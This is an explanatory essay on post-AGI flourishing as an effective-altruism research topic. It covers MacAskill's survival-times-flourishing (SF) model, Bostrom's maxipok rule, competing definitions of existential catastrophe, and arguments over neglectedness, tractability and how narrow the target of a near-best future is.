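# Post-AGI flourishing as a research topic, and how it differs from reducing existential risk

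## What post-AGI flourishing means and where the topic came from

Researchers who study post-AGI flourishing ask how good the long-run future will be if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, and whether anything people do now could make it better. The topic developed within effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It grew alongside older work on preventing human extinction and keeping AI systems from taking over the world.

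Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would result if AI did the work of improving AI. It could bring superintelligence soon after AGI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

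Researchers treat the question as pressing because they think some choices made around the arrival of AGI might be permanent. They call this lock-in, meaning that some feature of civilisation becomes almost impossible to change for a very long time. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi forecast that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, summarises it in *Against Maxipok*, which adds that people could still influence which arrangements last and whether lock-in happens at all. The forecast is only that lock-in could happen, but if it is even fairly likely, leaving the quality of the future to later generations is a gamble, since they may inherit arrangements they cannot alter.

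### Two senses of "flourishing"

MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) draws the central distinction, between two ways to make the future go better. One is to raise Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a future of near-zero value this century. The other is to raise Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid that, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

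In MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected series this essay opens, he and Fin Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

In its more familiar sense, "flourishing" means how well a person's life goes for that person. Bostrom (2003) used it this way in *Astronomical Waste*, listing human flourishing, meaningful relationships and noble character as possible parts of welfare. The plain word for this is well-being, and it can differ greatly from Flourishing.

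Imagine ten billion healthy, free and contented humans whose comfort depends on the labour of a trillion conscious digital minds that suffer and have no legal standing. A survey of the humans would find very high well-being, but the future as a whole might have no value, or negative value, because there are a hundred suffering minds for each contented person. If the software had no experiences, the future would be far better, even though the human lives would be exactly the same.

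MacAskill points out that people who picture a utopia tend to describe their own society without its worst flaws and with more of what they already want. He thinks the step from today's world to that common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. Whether he is right depends on contested views about what has value. If he is, a civilisation without suffering, whose people report that life is wonderful, could still have missed most of what was possible.

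### The older agenda

The case for putting survival first begins with what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost while the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, remains unsettled. He supposed that it holds about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives roughly 10³⁸ potential lives lost for every century of delay. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second.

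Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians was "Minimize existential risk!", which he put ahead of speeding up technology, otherwise one of their highest priorities. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can shift the start of settlement by years or decades at most, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million is one percent of a billion. He did not extend the maxim unchanged to people who hold that only present and actual future persons matter, and not the loss of merely possible ones. They have to weigh safety against speed, because early technology might save people who are alive now.

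That paper assumed that future lives would be worth living, a premise that matters a good deal for later work. Bostrom called the assumption weak because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably also be able to provide the minimal conditions for a worthwhile life. The assumption was enough for his purpose, but it treats quality as a threshold that the future either meets or doesn't, and it infers what a civilisation would provide from what it could provide. If worthwhile futures differ in value by a factor of ten or a hundred, most of the variation is above that threshold.

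His next major statement was much less open to that complaint. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life descended from Earth before its time, or to ruin for good most of what such life could desirably become. He divided such risks by their relation to "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved:

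- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

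"Dismally" here means that the future realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards. Bostrom's examples include a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, a world full of minds far less happy than they could have been, and vast numbers of very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient. The last example is very close to the situation that worries MacAskill, but Bostrom described it twelve years earlier, as an existential risk.

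The same paper proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is based on how many people could live in the future. If Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point then has an expected value of a hundred million lives, without counting space settlement or digital minds.

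Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford, set out the agenda at book length in *The Precipice* (2020). He sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". Where Bostrom wrote of a "small part" of the attainable value, Ord's description implies almost none, so it much less clearly covers a pleasant but mediocre future. Ord was also interested in the upside, and said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book that thinking about how good the future could be is what really motivates him.

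### Broad and narrow senses of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe, in the broad sense, is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, while the narrow sense covers only events that leave a future of almost no value. MacAskill uses the narrow sense to define Surviving, so a civilisation that permanently achieves only a tenth of its potential still counts as having Survived.

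The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveying the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), finds this too restrictive because it leaves out outcomes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, that analysts fear about as much. It is also of no use to people who doubt, based on some views in population ethics, that extinction would be very bad, but who would still call a global tyranny a catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They wanted to address the case of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, so it is unclear whether such a regime counts while that chance remains.

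Applying these definitions to four cases shows where they diverge.

| Case | Extinction only | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out next decade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems disempower humanity for good; some people live on in a nearly valueless world | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A totalitarian regime takes over, with a slight chance of escape | No | Unclear | Yes | Only if the future ends up nearly valueless |
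| A contented civilisation settles for good at a tenth of the best feasible value | No | Yes, if a tenth is a "small part" | Only if expected value was much higher before | No |

The two agendas, post-AGI flourishing and reducing existential risk, diverge over the contented civilisation. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the future is compared with. Bostrom compares the future with the potential humanity had. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare it with the value that could be expected before the event, so if a mediocre future was always the likely result, no event causes the loss.

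A researcher who tries to keep humanity from settling for a tenth of its potential is, by Bostrom's definition, reducing existential risk, so the difference between the agendas is partly a matter of definition. But the agendas don't overlap completely. Moving a future from 60% to 70% of the best feasible value would be a large gain, and few people would call a future at 60% dismally flawed.

The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk up to then had dealt exclusively with extinction. In 2025, MacAskill described the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value by reducing the risks of extinction and of takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use Bostrom's phrase typically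 mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion into space, although he coined it for the value lost through delay. All three examples quoted there concern extinction, one of them by asteroid.

Practice probably moved in this direction for several reasons. Bostrom noted that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, while identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a judgment about what is valuable. People with very different ethics can agree that a pandemic which kills everyone is a disaster and start work on vaccines, but they can't agree as easily that a prosperous society has failed to achieve what matters. Self-interest also plays a part, since most people want to avoid dying or losing control of their lives, but few, as MacAskill observes, care as strongly about subtle moral failures in the distant future.

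There was also an intellectual reason, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes explicit. An exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, because avoiding catastrophe then secures most of the value. MacAskill and Assadi reject this dichotomy, and with it maxipok as a sole priority. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the summary, replied that the post had mostly refuted a strong form of the rule, and that maxipok might remain a useful heuristic even if that form is false. That seems fair to Bostrom's text, which explicitly describes maxipok as a rule of thumb without absolute validity.

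### From trajectory changes to "Better Futures"

In May 2013, soon after Bostrom's paper appeared, the philosopher Nick Beckstead objected to an exclusive focus on existential risk. He argued that astronomical stakes show only that effects on the far future matter most, not that reducing existential risk is the best way to produce good effects. A larger problem can still be a worse place to put effort if it is harder to make progress on or already has plenty of people working on it. Beckstead proposed that altruists think about trajectory changes in general. EA Forum's *Trajectory change*, which traces the term to him, defines one as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example, and shaping a lasting constitution or moral norm might be a modest one. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. *Past and future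 trajectory changes* applies it only to improvements made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's reply to Beckstead at the time anticipated much of the present debate. He wrote that permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential risk. He conceded that the concept becomes less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value rather than falling into a very good group and a very bad one, though he also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best track over time. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question, but neither of them had evidence that could settle it.

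Two years later Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced terms for the upside. An existential eucatastrophe is an event, such as the origin of life, after which expected value is much higher than before, and existential hope is the chance of one. They noted that Bostrom's definition technically covers this already, because it measures the future against the most optimistic potential, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. But they found it more natural to think about events than about things that fail to happen. For example, a planet where life never begins doesn't seem to be undergoing a catastrophe that lasts billions of years. They also thought that people were already following both strategies, some by averting specific threats and others by trying to build a world robustly prepared for whatever comes.

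The long reflection, an idea closely associated with Ord, is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. The idea turned attention to how humanity should decide what to aim for. Much of the reasoning is in a 2013 paper by Bostrom, who argues that present ideas about value may be confused, so there is great option value in preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is good. He imagines a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wishes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one at the time.

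A period of reflection guards against that mistake, but it does not guarantee that anyone acts on the result. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, one of a series of forum posts on Ord's book, ends by promising a further post on this problem, where humanity maintains its potential but does not use it well.

Interest in good futures grew in a scattered way after that. Posts collected in EA Forum's *Flourishing futures* include a 2022 piece on research into ideal governance for AI and announcements of a 2023 podcast series about aspirational futures with AGI and Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. In March 2025 the forum held a debate week on whether to put the next unit of effort into reducing extinction risk or into improving the future by other means. Peter Wildeford, commenting in the debate's *Discussion Thread* (2025), doubted that the choice was as clear-cut as people thought,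 since much global catastrophic risk does not come from literal extinction.

Forethought released "Better Futures", a series of five essays and a supplement, on 3 August 2025. MacAskill wrote most of it, and Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. "Better Futures" claims that work on Flourishing is roughly comparable in priority to work on Surviving. MacAskill judges non-Flourishing to be a larger and more neglected problem than not Surviving, but probably a less tractable one, meaning that each added unit of effort makes less progress. The essays also argue that a great future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default, that present actions can have lasting effects on how good the future is, and that people can take concrete steps now to improve it.

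### What the series does not assume

MacAskill says that readers do not need to accept consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. The series is about how to bring about good outcomes, but it allows for other duties, including special obligations to people alive today, which he thinks generally favour work on survival. Readers do still have to believe that some futures are better than others and that the difference matters morally. MacAskill accepts that someone with no conception of good outcomes might find little of interest in the series. But he suspects that even such a person needs some substitute for that conception to say that a trillion tortured people is worse than a billion somewhat unhappy ones.

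The argument also doesn't require moral realism, which MacAskill defines as the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks. An antirealist can replace "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I would have after ideal reflection". This substitution works well enough for stating the problem, but it may affect the answer, because if there are no moral facts to discover, there is less reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions after reflection. MacAskill grants that a reader's position on realism might affect whether they expect future people to converge on the good.

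The series also avoids the kind of fixed picture of an ideal society that past utopians often had. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake, because people still have so much to learn about ethics and what is physically possible. He thinks people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. He prefers to aim for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

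Work on s-risks, which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, falls under Flourishing in his scheme, and he accepts that it could be the top priority under some values. The series still concentrates on making good futures better, partly because he expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bad things.

### Why the work is exploratory

This work is exploratory, as the series itself acknowledges. The closing essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, calls the better futures perspective "still embryonic" and says an enormous amount remains unknown. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a forum summary of that essay, describes the essay's proposals as closer to proof of concept than to finished plans. MacAskill also warns that the series relies heavily on abstract philosophical argument. He worries that such argument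 could lead him astray, and he does not ask readers to abandon common sense where the two conflict.

He calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against the whole perspective, and gives them as his reason for claiming only rough parity with work on survival. The areas he considers promising include preventing small groups from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as a willingness to accept correction, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. For each, somebody would have to show that effort now changes the outcome and that the change lasts. He makes the more modest claim that people should at least try to find out how tractable the work is. That is a good reason to fund research, but a weaker one for moving large numbers of people away from problems they already know how to make progress on.

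## Models that compare survival with flourishing

The claim that work on Flourishing deserves about as much priority as work on Surviving starts from a short calculation. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell 2025), the supplement to the series, calls it the SF model after its two factors. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it is harder to choose the inputs and to work out what the result means for someone deciding where to put money or a career.

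### The model and its arithmetic

"Value" in the model means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. MacAskill and Trammell separate what happens before 2100 from what happens later and, because they accept longtermism, look only at the later part. Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. The expected value (EV) of the future is then:

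EV = P(survival) × EV(future given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future given no survival)

The last term is zero by stipulation, which leaves the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future that follows.

Two adjustments complete the model. A civilisation that gets through this century could still perish in a later one, so the full formula has another factor, the chance of lasting for, say, the next billion years. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change that chance. A constant that multiplies every option leaves their ranking alone, so they divide it out. They admit that the assumption isn't strictly true, but they expect that relaxing it would help their case. The other adjustment concerns the word "zero". A takeover by misaligned AI would rarely leave a future of exactly no value, so a strict reading would put most existing work on existential risk under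 Flourishing. They therefore count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to Survive. The result is:

EV ≈ S × F

If humanity completely solved the problem of survival, S would rise to 1 and expected value would rise from S × F to F, a gain of F(1 − S). If it instead solved flourishing completely, F would rise to 1 and expected value would rise from S × F to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The ratio of the flourishing gain to the survival gain is therefore S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. A small increase in S raises expected value by F times that increase, and a small increase in F raises it by S times that increase, so the ratio for equal small increases is S/F. Both ratios are above 1 when S is larger than F and below 1 when F is larger.

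MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Solving survival would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and solving flourishing would add 72%, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio of full gains | Ratio for one percentage point |
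|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 2% | 72% | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 | 99 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.63 |

MacAskill and Trammell regard the range from the fourth row to the third as reasonable, lean towards its higher end, and settle on a ratio on the order of 100. The last row, which is not theirs, describes someone who thinks humanity has only an even chance of surviving but expects the survivors to do well. For that person, survival is four times as large a problem as flourishing. Someone who puts both S and F at 10% should regard the two problems as equally large.

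So the argument appeals to people who are optimistic about survival and pessimistic about what follows. For them, its direction is fairly robust, since with S at 80% the ratio is still 4 even if F is as high as 50%. But the size of the ratio depends heavily on whether great futures are as narrow a target, and future people as unlikely to be drawn to them, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue elsewhere in the series.

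MacAskill and Trammell think the gap might be wider still, because someone else could settle the stars if humans don't. They think that if humans died out but other species survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation, which would make S higher than people commonly assume. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. That lowers F, because some of what humanity gained would be lost to aliens.

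Let f be the expected value of humanity's future before accounting for aliens, f* the value of a best feasible future, and A the fraction of humanity's resources that aliens would otherwise use. If humanity and the aliens split contested resources evenly and use them equally well, F falls from f/f* to (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2). With f at 10, f* at 100 and A at one half, F drops from 10% to about 7.7%. This correction is modest and rests on a speculative premise, and the main argument doesn't need it.

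### From scale to priority

A problem's scale is how much would be gained by solving it completely. Effective altruists usually also ask how neglected and how tractable a problem is before they call it a priority.

MacAskill and Trammell's argument about neglectedness starts with what people would pay to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion in total. Nobody expects Americans to spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell expect some of this latent demand to turn into money and political attention as the dangers become more obvious. They see hardly any such demand for goals like putting resources outside the solar system to their best use.

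A popular topic can include neglected problems. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI. One overall guess is that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour involved.

They give several reasons to doubt that the work is tractable. Showing people that a danger is real may be much easier than persuading them to care about something they don't care about at all, and some people will resist. For example, the present generation might refuse AI systems welfare rights out of self-interest, even if granting them were right. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, whereas rules for space or for AI rights need governments, and often several of them. Many of the questions also arise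 late in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems will supply most of the labour and early human work may be irrelevant. Building a field also takes years, so MacAskill and Trammell think the work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

They are optimistic partly because of a general argument about how much tractability can vary. Suppose each doubling of resources solves a fixed share of a problem, and that the share is 10% for a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, the share would be 1%, so solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. A single doubling would nearly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and large neglected problems of that kind must be rare. They conclude that problems which seem at all tractable often lie within about two orders of magnitude of each other. This bound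 is helpful, but a difference in tractability of two orders of magnitude would still be as large as the whole advantage in scale that they claim.

They find the history of AI safety the most persuasive evidence. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover seemed to them very hard to make progress on, with almost nowhere to work or donate. Research then clarified which approaches were promising, new organisations took in money and talent, and early efforts to build the field succeeded. They expect work on flourishing to develop similarly, and propose starting with "baby" versions of the later problems. For example, researchers can study which values to give current AI systems before anyone has to choose values for a superintelligence. Governments will also soon have to settle rights over asteroid mining, and their decisions might set precedents for other star systems.

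AI safety shows that a field that looks hopeless can become workable. It is weaker evidence that Flourishing will, because it is a single case, and MacAskill and Trammell picked it knowing that it had worked out. AI safety also benefited from the fact that most people don't want to die, an advantage they themselves say Flourishing lacks.

They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which would roughly cancel its greater neglectedness and leave a hundredfold advantage in scale. Their central estimates therefore strongly favor Flourishing, but they claim only rough parity because they are so unsure about tractability.

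The caution is sensible because the ranges are very wide. Multiplying a scale ratio of 1.9 by 10 for neglectedness and 0.01 for tractability gives 0.19, which favours survival by about five to one. Multiplying the values at the opposite ends of the ranges gives a ratio of nearly 100,000 in favour of flourishing. The factors are also not independent, since public indifference makes the work both neglected and hard.

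They therefore recommend a portfolio with significant work on both problems, and expect personal fit to settle many career choices. They think many people interested in Flourishing would do best for now to build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities, and that many others would do more good in the better-developed parts of existential risk reduction.

### Which world gets saved

Multiplying S by F suggests that preventing a catastrophe rescues a future of average quality. Trammell had questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), years before he worked on the model, by asking how much the future is worth given that somebody has just averted a particular disaster. He explained in a comment thread, *How are the mentioned first and second objections distinct?*, that an effort to prevent nuclear war saves the world only if war would otherwise have come, and that a world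 in which war would have come is probably more dangerous.

His example contrasts two hypotheses about human psychology: that violence will keep declining until it disappears, or that some rage is permanent and will keep producing wars and mass torture. Deflecting an asteroid saves both kinds of world equally, but preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves the violent kind. If violent worlds have futures worse than nothing, a war that ends them acts as a "fuse" by preventing those futures.

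MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and that F, the value of the future if we survive, is 19% in the first case and 1% in the second, for an average of 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one, for an average of 20%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world is badly run is, by Bayes' rule, (0.5 × 0.38) / 0.20, or 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore only about one-fifth as valuable as the 10% average would suggest.

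With the same numbers, removing all risk in both worlds would add only 0.38% of the best feasible value, compared with 2% in the simple model. Making every surviving future a best feasible one would add about 70%. The second gain is about 185 times the first, up from 36 times in the simple model, even though average S and average F are the same as in MacAskill's example.

They see no strong reason to expect a similar penalty for improving Flourishing, since the worlds where somebody manages to do so don't obviously have a low chance of survival. They also credit the philosopher David Thorstad with a related point, that if there was a catastrophe to prevent, the annual risk is probably high, so the rescued civilisation may soon face another.

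The strength of this reasoning depends on why the danger arose. A commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that much risk comes from accidents, which are weak evidence of whether a society is violent. Trammell accepted that his nuclear and asteroid examples might therefore differ little. Another reader often used the reasoning to choose between projects, but was unsure whether it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

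The correlation can also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell describe a case in which a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than people now think. AI would then become dangerous faster, raising the risk of takeover, but the same computing power could also produce more of whatever is valuable, making the rescued future worth more. They think the pessimistic correlation is stronger but admit this is debatable. Their two-world example shows that the effect could be large, but its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real correlation.

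### What the ratio leaves out

A donor cannot infer from the size of a problem how much good additional work on it will do. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a project that raises S by one percentage point does as much good as one that raises F by an eighth of a point. To choose between them, the donor needs to know whether the money needed for that increase in S would also be enough for the increase in F. MacAskill and Trammell address this in their discussion of tractability, so the comparison depends on the estimate they are least sure of.

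F is also much harder to estimate than S, because it depends on the value of a best feasible future, and people know very little about outcomes that extreme. If someone comes to believe that the best futures are ten times better than they had thought, but doesn't change their view of ordinary futures, their estimate of F falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Non-Flourishing then looks like a much larger problem, but no project has become more effective, because each one now raises F by about a tenth as many percentage points as before. Very high scale ratios therefore depend partly on how good the best feasible future is assumed to be, and they aren't a sufficient reason to change jobs.

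In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that has no defined expectation. If so, anyone who ranks options only by expected total value would have to say that no real option is ever better than another. This would be just as much a problem for the usual case for survival, which also multiplies a probability by the expected value of the future. In their paper on maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi note that widely accepted physics seems to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter and energy in the accessible universe. Such a limit would keep the expectation finite, though the physics might be wrong.

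Futures worse than nothing also complicate the model, which assumes that F is positive because raising S would otherwise do harm. S-risks fall under F, even when they begin with an AI takeover, because a future full of suffering has a value far from zero. Preventing an AI takeover that would leave the universe empty therefore counts as work on Surviving, while preventing one that would fill it with suffering counts as work on Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this division can be unintuitive, but they could not find a better one.

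A fairly small chance of a terrible future can greatly change the model's results. Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 80%, and a surviving civilisation has a 90% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one and a 10% chance of a future worth −50%. The expected value given survival, F, is then 4%. Replacing the bad outcome with one worth nothing would raise F to 9% and add 4% of the best feasible value overall, five times the 0.8% added by guaranteeing survival. If the bad outcome were worth −100%, F would be −1%, and humanity's survival would be bad in expectation.

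MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as comparable happiness. He still suspects that work on achieving very good futures should generally take priority over work on reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), partly because researchers have struggled to find reliable ways to reduce s-risks, but he is far from certain.

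*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett 2026) invited critiques of the series during a week the EA Forum dedicated to it in April 2026. One participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that future people will probably be so different from people today that the future should count as neutral in expectation. If F were zero, survival would have no long-term value, and the only way to do long-term good would be to change what survivors do. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unlikely or unimportant. His reply doesn't show that F is positive.

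Many actions change both the chance of survival (S) and the value of the future if we survive (F). MacAskill and Assadi split an action's total effect into its existential impact, which is the change in S multiplied by the old F, and its trajectory impact, which is the new S multiplied by the change in F. If a programme of alignment research raised S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 11%, its existential impact would be 0.1% of the best feasible value and its trajectory impact would be 0.81%. Nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of what looks like survival work would then come from making the future better.

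A forum user who posts as jackva raised a similar objection to a debate on extinction risk versus other ways of improving the future, arguing that few projects predictably advance one more than the other. MacAskill and Trammell suggest some possible exceptions, such as rules for allocating resources in other star systems. For work on AI systems, though, the formula is more useful than the labels.

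The SF model also leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths of people now alive. It has no term for special obligations to those people, which MacAskill accepts generally favour survival. Anyone who gives these obligations real weight would need to add them to the survival side before comparing it with flourishing.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

In this model, following Bostrom's maxipok rule means raising S and ignoring F. MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which this lowers expected value. Terrorists have bioweapons capable of killing everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it raises S, even though it reduces expected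 value from 99% to 95% of what a safe and free civilisation could expect.

A defender of the rule would have to explain why real choices don't look like this. MacAskill and Assadi think its supporters rely on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. Their strict version adds that no action can move the future out of those two clusters. Suppose S is 80% and every surviving civilisation would reach 95% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would then raise expected value by 19 percentage points, while raising surviving civilisations to the best feasible value would add only 4. MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to support Dichotomy.

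The simplest argument appeals to convergence: any civilisation good enough to reach 1% of possible value may eventually reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is good but doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments so as not to be changed by them. This possibility refutes the claim that convergence is inevitable, but leaves open how likely convergence is.

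A defender of maxipok could hold that value has a low upper limit, so that almost any decent civilisation gets close to it. The main reply is that badness seems to have no matching lower limit. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system already comes close to the maximum value, while suffering keeps adding up across stars, the worst outcome is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would then make human survival bad in expectation, which would undermine maxipok. A commenter on Forethought's forum summary thought such futures very unlikely, except where someone creates suffering as a threat, because people whose lives were worse than death could end them. That exception matters, and the argument also assumes that future minds will be free to end their own lives.

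The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a civilisation that doesn't find it achieves almost none of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that even if it is true, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a group that wants the best use controls 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Increasing that share now would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

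The commenter who doubted futures full of suffering also replied, reasonably, that one group's share may be open to influence if there are only a few large groups, but that the differences between a vast number of groups would average out. The total would then be hard to shift, and avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy, on which outcomes fall into two clusters, and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should expect a mixture, which is not dichotomous. They notice that this reasoning has a gap, because Dichotomy could dominate the calculation if the best futures would be far better under it. Closing the gap requires comparing amounts of value across rival moral theories. Philosophers disagree about how to do that and whether it makes sense, so this part of the case against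 maxipok is suggestive rather than decisive.

A defender of maxipok can also give up Dichotomy and say that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because the effects of everything else eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives in some form. That rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, since a civilisation of AI systems that replaced humanity would still have come from humans. They also think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That forecast depends on evidence about whether choices made now can last.

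One proposed alternative to maxipok is to focus on "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Existential risks still qualify, as do the rights of digital beings and the rules for settling space.

Readers of the forum summary defended weaker versions of Bostrom's idea. One suggested that most lock-in that predictably moves humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, these losses would be existential catastrophes in the broad sense, and people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The two sides would then disagree only about smaller losses, like the 5% in the world government case.

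The same reader complained that MacAskill and Assadi show that maxipok sometimes fails but don't offer a better guide, because they list alternatives without showing that pursuing them would do more good on average. Another reader thought maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making procedure, to make permanent.

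## Philosophical arguments about how narrow the target is

Work on Flourishing looks like a large opportunity only if most futures in which humanity survives would fall far short of the best feasible one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that they would. It asks what share of those futures would be mostly great, meaning at least half as valuable as a best feasible future, if nobody made a serious and coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. It compares a near-best future to an uninhabited island that a ship is trying to reach. The essay considers the size of the island and leaves the skill of the navigators for later.

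MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to measure how good one future is relative to another. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, and 0.1 if it is exactly as good as the same gamble with a 10% chance. This works for any moral view that ranks all gambles in line with the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It doesn't work for some reasonable views, which hold that some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that leaving such views out is "a very substantive assumption".

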